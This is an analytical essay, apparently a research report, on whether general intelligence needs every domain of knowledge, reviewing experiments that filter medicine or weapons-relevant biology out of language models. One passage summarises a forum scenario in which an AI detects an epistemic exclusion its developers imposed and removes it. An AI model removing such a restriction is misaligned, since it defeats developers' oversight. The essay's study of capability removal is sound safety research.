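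The method failed for colour because the kind of animal doesn't predict it. Swans, sheep and polar bears, for example, are all white. Blind people can still memorise colours as separate facts, but they may make little use of them. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* mentions an earlier study in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruit and vegetables, yet did not use colour when sorting them into groups.

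Kim and colleagues didn't give anyone an intelligence test, and they recruited the blind participants at a national convention, where people may be more educated and active than average. But nobody seriously doubts that blind people are generally intelligent, and the blind participants' average of 15.5 years of education matched the sighted group's. Though blind from birth, they had learned much of what sight would have taught them. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* likewise found that blind and sighted people share most of their knowledge of objects and differ in the details, especially about animals.

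This suggests that a mind can be intelligent with a gap from the start, but that the gap may not last. The blind participants' knowledge stayed poorest where they couldn't infer the answer from other things they knew. Medicine is more like shape than colour, because someone who knows biology and chemistry can infer much of it.

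## Is knowledge too interconnected for one domain to be left out?

The strongest argument for breadth is based on the overlap between subjects, which also lets someone infer parts of medicine from biology and chemistry. If every subject is tied to others, a system that lacks medical knowledge will do badly in hospitals and also reason worse about any subject connected to medicine, possibly all of them.

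### Fodor on general thought

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor supplied the premises of this argument in his 1983 book *The Modularity of Mind*. He argued that specialised systems called modules, which run quickly and automatically, handle perception and language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* lists nine features that he gave them. One is informational encapsulation, which means that a module can't use knowledge held elsewhere in the mind. For example, two equal lines with different arrowheads still look unequal to someone who has just measured them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)* contrasts these modules with the "central" systems that form beliefs and make decisions.

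Fodor held that central thought is isotropic, meaning that any fact may bear on any other. In the 1860s, for example, the physicist Lord Kelvin calculated how long the Earth had taken to cool and concluded that it was too young for the slow evolution Darwin described. Facts about heat counted against a biological theory until the discovery of radioactivity helped show that the Earth is far older.

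Fodor also called central thought Quinean, after the philosopher W. V. Quine, because people assess a belief by how well it fits their whole system of beliefs. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's laws predicted, astronomers supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, because giving up the laws would have upset almost everything else they knew about motion. They found the planet, Neptune, in 1846.

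Fodor concluded that central thought isn't modular, and that scientists would struggle to explain it. He did not conclude that a general reasoner must understand every domain, and he thought there were probably truths that human minds can't grasp at all. But one can build an argument for breadth from his premises:

1. A general reasoner forms sound beliefs about most subjects it works on.
2. Any fact may bear on any belief.
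3. How sound a belief is depends on how well it fits the whole system of beliefs.
4. A reasoner with a sealed-off domain therefore lacks facts that may bear on its beliefs in other domains, and tests those beliefs against an incomplete system.
5. A reasoner needs the facts that may bear on a belief in order to judge it soundly.
6. So a reasoner with a sealed-off domain can't form sound beliefs in other domains either.
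7. So it is not a general reasoner.

Step 5 is the weak point because it moves from "may bear on" to "is needed for". Suppose a factory asks the system in the medicine example why its night shift makes so many mistakes. The machines work properly, but several workers have complained of headaches. Anyone who knows that carbon monoxide causes headaches and confusion will check the boiler. The system doesn't know this, so it ignores the headaches and recommends more training.

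The factory needed a medical fact this time, but most of its questions have nothing to do with medicine. If a medical fact changes the right answer to one question in 200, leaving out medicine lowers the system's accuracy by half a percentage point. We can't tell from Fodor's premises whether the true figure is one in 200 or one in three.

Step 5 also proves too much. Everyone is ignorant of nearly all facts, so if a sound belief required knowing every fact that might bear on it, nobody would have any sound beliefs.

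A more plausible version of step 5 is that a reasoner must be able to get a fact when it turns out to matter. A manager who has never heard of carbon monoxide poisoning can ask a doctor about the headaches. This version still counts against gaps that the reasoner is prevented from filling, but not against gaps it can fill by learning. The manager also needs a little medical knowledge to suspect that the headaches are a clue. This supports giving every system the basics of medicine, but not a doctor's expertise.

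### What a capable agent must know about its world

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem that is in some ways a modern version of the argument. The theorem concerns an agent in a world with a finite number of states, where each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The agent is given goals, each a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals. Its chance of achieving each goal must be at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent.

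A world model, in their sense, is an estimate of all those probabilities. They show that anyone who can see which actions the agent chooses for different goals can work out such a model, with an error of at most

$$\left|\hat{P}-P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Here $P$ is the true probability that an action has a certain result and $\hat{P}$ is the estimate. The proof relies on either-or goals. For example, an agent that treats 100 patients might win either if at most 60 recover or if more than 60 do, but have to commit to one option at the start. If we move the cut-off until the agent changes its choice, we learn roughly how often it expects the treatment to work.

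If $\delta$ is 0.1 and the treatment works half the time, the error is at most about 0.075 for an agent that can handle 101 sub-goals, and about 0.0075 for one that can handle 10,001. An agent that succeeds at long plans must therefore have learned a lot about how its world works, whether or not its designers gave it an explicit model. This counts against the roboticist Rodney Brooks's view that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model because the world can serve as its own model.

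The theorem links competence in a domain to knowledge of that domain, but the interconnection argument depends on a link between different domains. The theorem assumes that the agent is competent at the goals used to extract the model. A system that doesn't understand medicine would fail the medical goals, but one could still extract a good model of engineering from it. The theorem therefore does not show that competence in engineering requires a model of medicine.

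A competent agent may also be ignorant of rare events. If a drug has a side effect in one patient in 1,000, the error for the agent with 101 sub-goals can be as large as 0.0047, nearly five times the true probability. Such an agent might act as if the side effect never happened. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be perfect at goals that concern only the immediate result of its next action, even if nothing about the probabilities can be learned from its choices. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) similarly says that a world model should capture the properties relevant to its purpose rather than every aspect of its environment.

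The original theorem assumes the agent can see the complete state of its world, which no doctor or engineer can. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes this assumption and extends the result to less general agents.

The theorem suggests that a gap in knowledge could matter more in long projects. An engineering system can ignore the crew's health for an afternoon, but not during a two-year expedition, when somebody will probably fall ill and delay the work.

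### The basement and the number 333

An epistemic exclusion is a hypothetical design under which an AI does not model some part of reality, or models it only crudely. Suppose an AI is very good at predicting everything except what is in your basement. It may still need to predict your electricity bill. The meter shows about two kilowatt-hours a day more than the upstairs appliances use, and this extra load switches on and off every twenty minutes. The AI can't represent a freezer in the basement, so it adds an "unexplained load" to its model that switches on and off at the same times. It also learns that this load rises in hot weather and that you buy less frozen food when it stops. By trying to predict the rest of the world accurately, the AI has modelled the freezer under another name.

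A mathematical version is harder still. Imagine an excellent mathematician who must never know whether 333 is prime, meaning that only 1 and 333 divide it exactly. It isn't prime, and ordinary arithmetic shows this in several ways:

- The digits of 333 add up to 9. Since 100 is 99 + 1 and 10 is 9 + 1, we can write 333 as (3 × 99 + 3 × 9) + (3 + 3 + 3). Nine divides both brackets, so it divides 333.
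- Three times 111 is 3 × (100 + 10 + 1), which is 300 + 30 + 3, or 333.
- Nine times 37 is 270 + 63, also 333.

The developers might therefore stop the mathematician from adding the digits of 333 or from completing any multiplication that gives it. Then it couldn't work out the price of nine stamps at 37 pence each. It would still know that 3 × 110 is 330 and 3 × 112 is 336, so it could easily work out what comes between. To hide that as well, they would have to interfere with the rule that adding one more three raises the total by three. Nearly all arithmetic uses that rule, so they couldn't keep the mathematician from finding out about 333 without making it bad at mathematics.

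The basement is easier to exclude because its contents don't follow from general rules. An unread letter in a box may affect nothing outside the basement, so an AI could predict everything else perfectly without knowing about it. Some medical facts follow from general rules, and others don't. The system in the medicine example can design a pump, so it knows that pressure builds up behind a weak one. If it learned that the heart pumps blood through slightly leaky vessels, it could probably work out why a failing heart makes the ankles swell. But it couldn't deduce from engineering that a rash starting behind the ears suggests measles.

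Even those who raise these difficulties accept that a partial exclusion may be good enough in practice. A developer who doesn't want an AI to manipulate people may be satisfied if it predicts them only crudely, for example by assuming that they buy umbrellas when it rains. The developer can also accept slightly worse predictions about other things. The basement and 333 examples are difficult because they require complete ignorance of one thing and the best possible performance on everything else.

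A more speculative worry is that the AI itself will remove the exclusion. *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation*, a forum post, discusses AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's suggestion to stop an AI from thinking about distant superintelligences that might influence it. In the post's scenario, the AI notices the block, suspects that a hostile superintelligence put it there, and removes it. This requires an AI that can inspect and change its own design, and by the post's own account, one scenario is a weak basis for a general conclusion.

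### Why most knowledge may be only loosely connected

The economist Herbert Simon gave a strong reason to doubt that everything depends on everything else. He argued that many complex systems are nearly decomposable, meaning that connections are strong within their parts and weak between them. His example was a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms let a little through, and the thin partitions between the cubicles in each room let through much more.

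Suppose the temperature difference between two cubicles in the same room halves every hour, while the difference between two rooms shrinks by 1% an hour. If both start at 10 degrees, after ten hours the cubicles differ by about a hundredth of a degree and the rooms by about nine degrees. Over a short period, we can predict the temperature in one room while ignoring the others. After 300 hours, the rooms differ by only half a degree, so we can't ignore the heat that has passed between them. To account for it, we need only each room's average temperature, not a reading from every cubicle.

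If knowledge is organised in clusters, anatomy, physiology and pharmacology are closely connected to one another but only loosely connected to engineering. An engineer designing a workshop needs to know that years of loud noise damage hearing, but not how the cells of the inner ear die. A developer could then remove most of medicine from an AI system and leave a short list of results that other subjects use. The system would do nearly as well outside medicine, though the small losses might add up over a long project.

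Simon noted an exception in economics. Most industries trade heavily with only a few others, but household consumption has strong links to nearly all of them. Some domains of knowledge may also have strong links to nearly all the others. Arithmetic is probably one, since a system without it would struggle in physics, accounting and cooking. An understanding of people may be another, since so many tasks involve them. Medicine is linked to many domains too, but most of those links seem to involve only basic medical knowledge.

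Simon also admitted that the world may look nearly decomposable partly because people fail to notice the parts that aren't. An AI that could follow connections too complicated for humans might therefore lose more from a gap in its knowledge than a human would.

### Specialised modules and human experts

Fodor thought only perception and language were modular, but some of his readers went further. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes massive modularity, the view that the whole mind is modular, including the systems responsible for thought. This view is popular in evolutionary psychology, where Leda Cosmides and John Tooby proposed that people have a specialised mechanism for spotting cheats.

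Cosmides and Tooby's evidence came from a puzzle in which people check whether a rule holds. When the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other, most people get it wrong because they don't turn over the odd numbers. But when the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 18, most people correctly check the beer drinkers and the under-18s. Cosmides and Tooby inferred that people don't use one general ability for both. But the beer rule is about what people must do, while the card rule is about how things are, and critics think this difference could explain the result without a special mechanism.

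If thought is modular, a mind could lose one module and keep the rest, though medicine is too recent to have an evolved module. Fodor objected that something has to decide which module should handle a problem. The system in the factory failed because it didn't recognise the headaches as a medical problem, and a module for medicine would have been useless unless something sent the problem to it.

Human experts are more convincing evidence that one domain can be left out. A structural engineer can have a distinguished career without knowing any organic chemistry, and most scientists couldn't pass a first-year exam in most other sciences. If facts from every field often mattered to every other, these people would keep making mistakes that a broader education would have prevented. They presumably make some, but not enough to stop them doing excellent work.

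However, experts know the basics of many fields and rely on other people for the rest. *What General Intelligence Requires* cites Edwin Hutchins's study of navigation on ships, in which the crew, their instruments and their procedures together produced a solution that no one person computed. A system that doesn't understand medicine could likewise consult a doctor, but it would have to know when to do so. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine or find an engineer. To choose well, the robot has to judge how hard the repair is, so even handing over a task takes some knowledge of it.

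### Are the requirements of general intelligence domains or capacities?

*What General Intelligence Requires*, by Subhomoy Bakshi, who works at a law firm in New Delhi, proposes 23 requirements that can't be reduced to one another. Bakshi examines six in detail:

- symbols connected to things in the world
- causal reasoning
- a body
- participation in a culture that passes on knowledge
- participation in institutions
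- the ability to reason about other agents' incentives

These are capacities or conditions, not domains like medicine. A system can reason about why a bridge collapsed without knowing what causes a fever. The items on the full list that come closest to domains are reasoning about incentives and "social intelligence", which both involve understanding other agents. Bakshi defines general intelligence as the capacity to acquire and use competence in any domain, given enough time and information. Under that definition, a generally intelligent system can lack medical knowledge as long as nothing prevents it from learning medicine.

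Bakshi claims that progress on one of the 23 requirements doesn't bring progress on the others. Even if that's true, removing one could damage the others. Learning the alphabet doesn't enable a child to understand Tolstoy, but an adult who forgot the alphabet couldn't read him at all. Bakshi's claim therefore doesn't necessarily favour Simon's loosely connected parts over Fodor's web.

The evidence for the list is also thin. Bakshi describes 17 of the requirements as candidates that need more investigation and acknowledges that humans are the only available example of general intelligence. Some requirements may therefore be features of people rather than of intelligence.

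### Two predictions

The interconnection argument leads to two predictions that researchers can test.

The first is that removing a domain harms the rest. To test this, researchers can train two otherwise identical systems, one without any medicine, and compare them on everything else. If the argument is right, the system without medicine should do worse, especially in neighbouring subjects like biology and in long projects. The loss should be small if Simon is right, and most of it should disappear when the developers leave in the basics of medicine.

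The second prediction is that a system can rebuild the missing domain from the rest, as the mathematician could with 333. A system that knows biology, chemistry and statistics but has never read any medicine should be able to work out medical facts. Researchers have begun to test both predictions on language models.

The predictions partly work against each other, because a system that quickly rebuilds medicine won't suffer for long from its absence. It therefore helps to consider the possible results together:

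| | The system can rebuild the domain | The system can't rebuild the domain |
|---|---|---|
| **Removal does serious harm elsewhere** | The harm lasts only until the system closes the gap, unless something enforces it | The other domains depend on this one, so general intelligence requires it |
| **Removal does little harm elsewhere** | The system works well without the domain, but the gap may not last | A capable system with a lasting gap is possible |

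## What happens to language models trained without one domain?

Researchers can test whether removing a domain from a language model's training data harms its abilities in other domains, because they control everything the model reads. Nobody has that much control over what a person learns.

### How to leave a domain out

A language model begins as a very large set of numbers, called parameters, with random values. During training, a program feeds it text and adjusts the parameters to make it better at predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The model learns what helps it predict that text. Without medical text, training does little to teach it that diabetes involves insulin.

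Pretraining data filtering makes use of this in four steps:

1. The developers decide what counts as medicine, and a small, cheap program called a classifier labels the training text accordingly.
2. They remove the medical text, either as whole documents or as single tokens.
3. They train one model on what remains and an otherwise identical model on everything.
4. They test both models on medicine and on the subjects they wanted to keep.

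The choice in the second step matters because subjects mix within documents. A history of the Brooklyn Bridge explains how caissons, the pressurised chambers in which men dug the foundations, work, and mentions that workers who came up from them too quickly fell ill. A filter that removes medical text by deleting whole documents has to either delete the engineering along with the medicine or keep both.

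GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from English documents that occasionally contained a few words of it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) gives this as a reason to filter tokens instead of whole documents, since stray passages can teach a model a lot. The paper reports the most detailed experiment on removing medicine from a model's training data.

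### Models without medicine

Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and wanted their models to keep biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. Their definition of medicine included symptoms, treatments, drugs, human physiology, immunology, neurology and the study of viruses. It excluded psychology, public health, pregnancy and childcare, so the gap differs slightly from the one in this report's example. A model could still read that parents worry about a feverish baby, although the filter might catch the word "feverish".

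Rathi and Radford labelled the text using features inside a larger model, Google's Gemma 2 9B. A tool called a sparse autoencoder splits such a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. They found about 600 that responded to medical topics. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these, or if it stood next to a medical token and activated at least one. The second rule helps to catch all of a phrase like "insert the catheter" instead of just the last word. They then trained a small classifier to imitate these labels, because running the large model over all the training text would have taken too much computation. The classifier disagreed with the original labels on about 11% of tokens.

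By its count, only 23% of the documents contained no medical tokens. A separate document classifier labelled 18% of them as medical, but only about half the tokens in those documents were medical by the original labels. Document filtering therefore let many medical passages through and threw away a lot of non-medical text.

Token filtering had two versions, masking and removal. Take the sentence "Workers who surfaced too quickly developed joint pain and paralysis, so the engineers slowed the lifts." With masking, the model reads the whole sentence but is never trained to predict "joint pain and paralysis". It still learns to predict the words about the lifts from a context that includes the symptoms, so it may learn that the symptoms are something to avoid. With removal, a blank marker replaces each medical token, which hides more of the medicine but leaves gaps in the surrounding text. The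 model then learns only that something happened to the workers and that the engineers slowed the lifts.

### What a slowdown of 7,000 means

Rathi and Radford first measured each model's loss on medical papers. Loss measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. They turned the difference in loss into a "compute slowdown", which is the computing a filtered model used divided by the computing an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss. For example, if a filtered model reaches a medical loss of 3.5 after 1,000 units of computing and an ordinary model reaches it after 10, the slowdown is 1,000/10 = 100.

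For the largest models, the slowdown in medicine was about 30 times with document filtering and over 7,000 times with token removal. An ordinary model would need less than a seven-thousandth of the computing to predict medical papers as badly as the model trained with token removal. That filtered model would probably need more than 7,000 times as much training to catch up, because extra computing improves filtered models more slowly in medicine than it improves ordinary ones. For the same reason, the slowdown was greater in larger models.

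The exact figure of 7,000 deserves some caution. Rathi and Radford increased the training text in proportion to model size, so training compute grows roughly with the square of size. A 7,000-fold slowdown therefore corresponds to an ordinary model about 84 times smaller, with some 22 million parameters. Their main series starts at 61 million, so they may have had to extend the trend beyond the models they measured. It is safer to say that the slowdown was in the thousands.

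### Exams and free answers

Rathi and Radford also gave the largest models exams, since a model that predicts papers badly may still understand medicine. On questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the American medical licensing exam, the filtered models scored about as well as they would have by guessing. Rathi and Radford tested the retained subjects with parts of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects from law to physics. They report no noticeable loss in the retained subjects, although their chart shows slightly lower biology scores after token filtering. Other sciences and the humanities were unaffected.

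They then asked the models common health questions, and another AI model graded the answers. With token filtering, correctness was at least ten times lower than in the ordinary model, and relevance and coherence were three or four times lower. Document filtering lowered these scores less.

The answers are more informative than the grades. The model trained with masking blamed botulism, a form of poisoning usually caused by contaminated food, on bullying, peer pressure and social media. The model trained with removal said that a cold is a lack of heat, usually below 10°C. It also said that lung cancer could be cured, and recommended regular lung cleaning and keeping the lung out of the sun. The ordinary model didn't have a doctor's knowledge, but it correctly attributed botulism to a bacterial toxin in food and colds to viruses.

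These mistakes seem to come from missing concepts rather than missing facts. The filtered model's training data had evidently included "cold" as a word for temperature and "cleaning" as a way to maintain equipment, and the model produced fluent advice from those meanings without any indication that the subject was beyond its knowledge.

Even so, a simple statistical test on the filtered models' internal activity could tell medical words from other words almost as well as it could in ordinary models. It was much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease in the smallest models, the only ones Rathi and Radford checked for this. When they trained their largest models to decline medical questions, the one trained with removal declined them twice as often as the ordinary model and was no more likely to decline other questions. They suspect it had learned to separate words it had trained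 on from words it hadn't.

This matters for a system that is supposed to consult a doctor when necessary. It might well recognise that it should pass on a question full of medical terms, but it would have more trouble with the night shift's headaches, where the question is about a factory and hardly any of the words are medical.

### The cost to biology

Rathi and Radford also varied how strict the filter was, removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens from the training data of models with 521 million parameters. As the filter got stricter, the models became worse at predicting both medical and biology papers. For the same loss in medicine, token filtering did less harm to biology than document filtering did.

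Very strict filters lowered performance in all areas, as expected when they discard up to half the text. Larger models were affected less because they learned more from the harmless text that remained. A developer with enough computing power can therefore use a cruder filter.

When a model trained without medicine does worse at biology, it is hard to tell how much of the loss comes from not understanding medicine. Any filter makes mistakes near the boundary between the two subjects, and a stricter one deletes more passages that are really about biology. The model may do worse simply because it has read less biology, which would not be evidence that understanding biology depends on understanding medicine.

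### Removing dangerous biology from a larger model

The largest of these experiments used models with 6.9 billion parameters. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried to keep the models from learning biology that could help someone build a weapon, a much narrower domain than medicine. They trained the models on 550 billion tokens, including a final stage of 50 billion with extra scientific and instructional material.

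The strong filter deleted every document that contained at least two terms from a keyword list. It removed 8.42% of documents in the main stage and 9.36% in the final stage. In a second version, a classifier reviewed the documents the keywords caught in the final stage and restored the harmless ones, so the filter removed only 4.96% there.

To test the removed domain, the researchers started from a public set of four-option questions. A model could score 46% on this set by always choosing the longest answer, so they dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder version, the model never saw the options side by side, and the researchers checked which answer it assigned the highest probability. Guessing scores about 25% on both versions.

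| Test | No filter | Keywords throughout | Keywords, with classifier in the final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed domain, options shown together | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Removed domain, options scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| PIQA (common sense about physical objects) | 76.4% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| LAMBADA (guessing the last word of a passage) | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.1% |
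| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 55.8% | 55.9% | 55.8% |
| Average of the four general tests | 56.0% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

O'Brien and colleagues conclude that filtering did not damage unrelated abilities, and the table mostly supports them. The only result that might count against this is the 1.7-point fall on MMLU with the strong filter. Only four of MMLU's 57 subjects cover general biology, virology and medical genetics. If all subjects counted equally, scores in those four would have had to fall by 24 points each to explain the drop, which would leave them slightly below guessing if they started near the average. So either scores in other subjects fell a little or the MMLU score varies that much between training runs.

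The second filter left the model about as ignorant of dangerous biology as the strong filter did, but MMLU fell by only 0.1 points. This suggests that the missing domain didn't cause the strong filter's larger drop, which probably came from losing harmless science along with the dangerous kind. The LAMBADA scores are also a reason not to read much into small differences. There is no obvious reason why knowing less virology would make a model seven points better at guessing the last word of a passage.

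O'Brien and colleagues then tested whether the filtered models could use information they had never learned. They wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and included the relevant abstract in each prompt. The filtered models did well, much like the unfiltered one. But the questions were meant to be trivial for any non-expert who had the abstract. Finding an answer in a paragraph is much easier than learning a subject from a textbook, so this is only weak evidence that the models could learn what they were missing.

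They could prevent even this with circuit breaking, a further round of training that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes text on a chosen topic. Models with both filtering and circuit breaking did badly on the questions even when the answer was provided. This is the closest these experiments come to enforcing a gap inside the model, without an external screen. Filtering is better than later fixes at resisting attempts to retrain the missing knowledge into a model, but none of these methods stops every attack.

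### Confining a domain to a removable part

Developers can let a model learn a domain in one part of its network and then delete that part, instead of withholding the domain from training. Ordinarily, each training passage can change parameters throughout the network. The gradient lists the changes that would improve the model's prediction of that passage. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) block part of the gradient depending on the text, so that a passage on viruses mainly changes a reserved group of parameters. They delete this group after training.

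This method is less sensitive to labelling mistakes. If the classifier misses a page about viruses, the reserved group already helps to predict it, so training puts less pressure on the rest of the network to learn it. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. In one experiment, they routed just 20 tokens, including "virus", "DNA" and "vaccine", in a model with 0.7 billion parameters, and the effect extended to virology text without those tokens.

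Deleting the reserved group did serious harm at first, raising loss by 1.69 on virology text and 1.94 on ordinary web text. It therefore damaged general ability even more than the virology knowledge it targeted. A short round of further training on ordinary text repaired most of this damage. The researchers then let the model relearn what it could from two virology texts. Compared with before the deletion, its loss was still 0.18 higher on virology text and 0.03 higher on ordinary text, which means that it typically gave the correct next token about 17% less probability on virology text and about 3% less on ordinary text.

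Cloud and colleagues note that abilities may be entangled, so that removing one necessarily harms another. They hope to reduce that harm, but don't claim that it can always be avoided.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), by Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, presents an improved version. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and set out to remove its knowledge of biology, the subject of 3.7% of the text. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads, which pass information between words, and 64 of 4,096 other processing units. Biology articles could change only this reserved part. For a tenth of the other articles, they switched the reserved part off so the rest of the network learned to work without it. The remaining articles could change the whole network.

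They compared this model with one trained on everything and with two filtered models. One filter removed the articles labelled as biology, and a stricter one also removed medicine, chemistry and the earth sciences. All the models used the same amount of computing.

The new method removed more biology than either filter. It reduced general knowledge by about as much as wasting 5% of the computing would have (6% by another figure in the same paper). The filtered models became slightly better than the ordinary model at culture, geography and history, because the computing saved by filtering was used to train them on other subjects. This is a small piece of evidence for Goldfeder and colleagues' view that specialising frees capacity.

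The model trained without biology articles was worse than the ordinary model at predicting articles in the neighbouring fields of medicine, chemistry and the earth sciences, even though more computing went into training it on those fields. Shilov and colleagues had expected this. The result is the most direct sign in any of these experiments that removing one domain harms others, and it fits Herbert Simon's idea that knowledge forms clusters.

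But the way the articles were labelled could also explain this result. Each Wikipedia article got only one label, so an article on a parasite might count as biology even if half of it described a disease. Removing biology articles would then remove some medicine as well. The medical articles may have become harder to predict because the model had read less about medicine, not because understanding medicine requires biology.

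A filtered model is like a person born blind, while a model with a deleted part is more like a patient after a brain injury, because the rest of the network developed alongside the lost domain and may have learned from it. The general damage in the 0.7-billion-parameter model came partly from removing parts that other abilities had come to use, just as a stroke that impairs language can also impair other abilities.

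### Work from 2026 and the question of scale

Today's leading models are far larger than any of these or any in the newer work. *DETER* (2026) also removes medicine, combining filtering with training that pushes the model away from the subject. Its largest model has about 1 billion parameters, and it explicitly makes no claim about larger models or other domains. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) extends filtering to protein models, and cites Rathi and Radford's series, which stops at 1.8 billion parameters, as the most relevant evidence on scaling. It also notes that a developer who confines a domain to a removable part of a model gets two models from one training run, one with the domain for trusted users and one without it. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) likewise aims to give some users abilities that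 others don't get.

Some leading developers filter dangerous text from their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none of them had said precisely what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the result. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists as an open question whether filtering one domain can have substantial unintended effects on another.

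Removing a domain could hurt a larger model either more or less than a small one. A small model trained without medicine may be no worse at engineering, because it could never have combined the two. A larger model that does combine them has more to lose. But a larger model also learns more from the remaining text, so it may compensate better. Rathi and Radford warn that sufficiently capable models might learn a domain from the few examples the filter misses.

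### Testing problems that need both domains

The results so far count against the strongest form of the interconnection argument. A model with so little medical knowledge that it interprets "cold" as a temperature did not do badly on physics and history, as it should have if a third of all questions outside medicine depended on medical knowledge. Removing a domain from training seems to leave performance on unrelated subjects almost unchanged and to reduce it slightly at most on related ones.

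These tests do not rule out a weaker form of the argument, because they could hardly have detected the predicted harm. The loss could be as small as half a percentage point, and the general scores in the table above vary by more than that for no clear reason. Exam questions are also unlikely to reveal the loss, because exam writers fit each question to one subject. A physics exam contains even fewer problems that require a medical fact than a physicist's work does.

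A better experiment would use problems that require both the missing domain and a retained one. For example, a model might have to plan how quickly the lift should bring workers up from the pressurised chamber of a caisson. It would need engineering to work out the pressures and the schedule, and medicine to predict that a rapid fall in pressure forms bubbles of gas in the blood. A model trained without medicine would probably choose the fastest speed that is safe for the machinery.

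Researchers could train four versions of one model:

- one on all the text
- one without medicine
- one without medicine except for the basics that most adults know
- one without an equal amount of text on something unrelated, such as sport, to measure the effect of simply having less to read

Each version would then answer the same problem in several forms. In the plain form, the prompt omits the danger. In another, the prompt includes a limit on how fast workers can safely lose pressure. In a third, the limit comes from the lift's rubber seals, which crack if the pressure falls too quickly. The seal problem has the same structure and arithmetic as the medical one, but requires no medical knowledge.

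Suppose the ordinary model solves 70% of the plain problems and the model without medicine solves 30%. If the model without medicine also solves 70% when the prompt states the limit, it lacked only that fact. If it stays at 30% but matches the ordinary model on the seals, it can reason about limits but can't apply them to a body it doesn't understand. If it also fails on the seals, and the model without sport does not, the loss of medical training has damaged its engineering reasoning. Only this last result would support the claim that a mind needs to understand medicine to think well about other things.

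The model would have to be large enough for the ordinary version to solve most of the problems, since a model that fails them anyway can't show a loss. The models of O'Brien and colleagues, at 45% on MMLU, would probably be too weak. The researchers should also take a separate sample of problems from real engineering projects to find out how often they involve medicine. Filtering would take little computing, since the most thorough filter that O'Brien and colleagues used needed only 0.83% as much as training the model. Most of the computing would go into training four large models from scratch, three of them with something deliberately left out.

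## Would a generally intelligent system learn the missing domain by itself?

The filtered models' gap in medicine lasted partly because the models were small and their training had ended. A generally intelligent system would presumably go on learning, and it seems that no such system could permanently fail to understand medicine. If it can learn medicine when it encounters the subject, the gap is temporary. If something prevents it from learning medicine, it can't adapt to a subject that any bright student can learn, so it falls short of the definitions that equate general intelligence with the ability to learn.

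Hassabis would probably agree. In an interview published by CMSWire, he called learning "synonymous with intelligence" and said the "general" in AGI refers to whether a system can learn new knowledge in any domain.

### Does a learnable gap always close?

A system that can learn a subject won't necessarily do so. Most tax lawyers who could have become doctors never learn medicine. To fill a gap in its knowledge, a system has to encounter the material, recognize that it needs it, and remember what it learned.

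Today's models are bad at the last of these. In heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*, Hassabis says current AI has a "goldfish brain" because it can search the internet but forgets what it found when the session ends. Suppose a model without medicine reads a cardiology textbook on Monday and correctly explains a patient's swollen ankles. On Tuesday it's as ignorant as before, unless somebody supplies the book again or the model kept notes. The gap could last for years even though the model can learn the subject. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models were in roughly this position when they answered questions about dangerous biology from an abstract in the prompt.

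This is a way out of the dilemma, but it relies on a second defect, the "goldfish brain", which Hassabis gives as a reason current systems are still far from AGI. If developers solve this memory problem, they will also make gaps harder to maintain.

Whether the system encounters the material depends on its job. A system that only designs pumps for one company may go for months without seeing anything medical, while one that talks to millions of people will see it constantly because people often ask about their health. So a system that remembers what it learns and works with the public seems likely to close a learnable gap, but this doesn't follow logically for all intelligent systems.

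### How much does one enforced gap take away?

One reply to the other half of the dilemma is that a single enforced gap removes very little. A system that can learn 999 of 1,000 equally weighted subjects keeps 99.9% of its ability to learn. Taken literally, Hassabis's requirement that a system be able to learn in any domain would also exclude a person with severe dyscalculia, which hardly anyone would accept.

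I think this reply is right if enforcing the gap removes only medicine, but it may have to remove more. A veterinary manual explains what insulin does in a dog. A history of Victorian London describes how cholera spread through the water supply, and an insurer's tables show who dies of what. Developers who want a thorough gap have to block these too. If that means losing another 20 of the 1,000 subjects, the system can still learn about 98% of them. The loss would be enormous for arithmetic, as in the earlier example of an epistemic exclusion, where hiding a single fact about 333 damaged most of the mathematician's work.

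A thorough screen would also have to understand some medicine to recognise, for example, that a factory's report on headaches and a faulty boiler is partly about poisoning. The product would then include a part that understands medicine, used to keep another part from learning it. A small classifier can catch most openly medical text without much understanding, but a capable system could learn from the text the classifier misses.

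If the developers can keep the loss small, it disqualifies the system only under the definitions that demand every domain, or every important one.

### A model that stopped reading in 1930

All this assumes that a capable system could learn a domain its training left out. One way to test this is to train a model on old text and then give it a subject that didn't exist when the text was written. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model they trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. They chose that date because works published before then are out of copyright in the United States.

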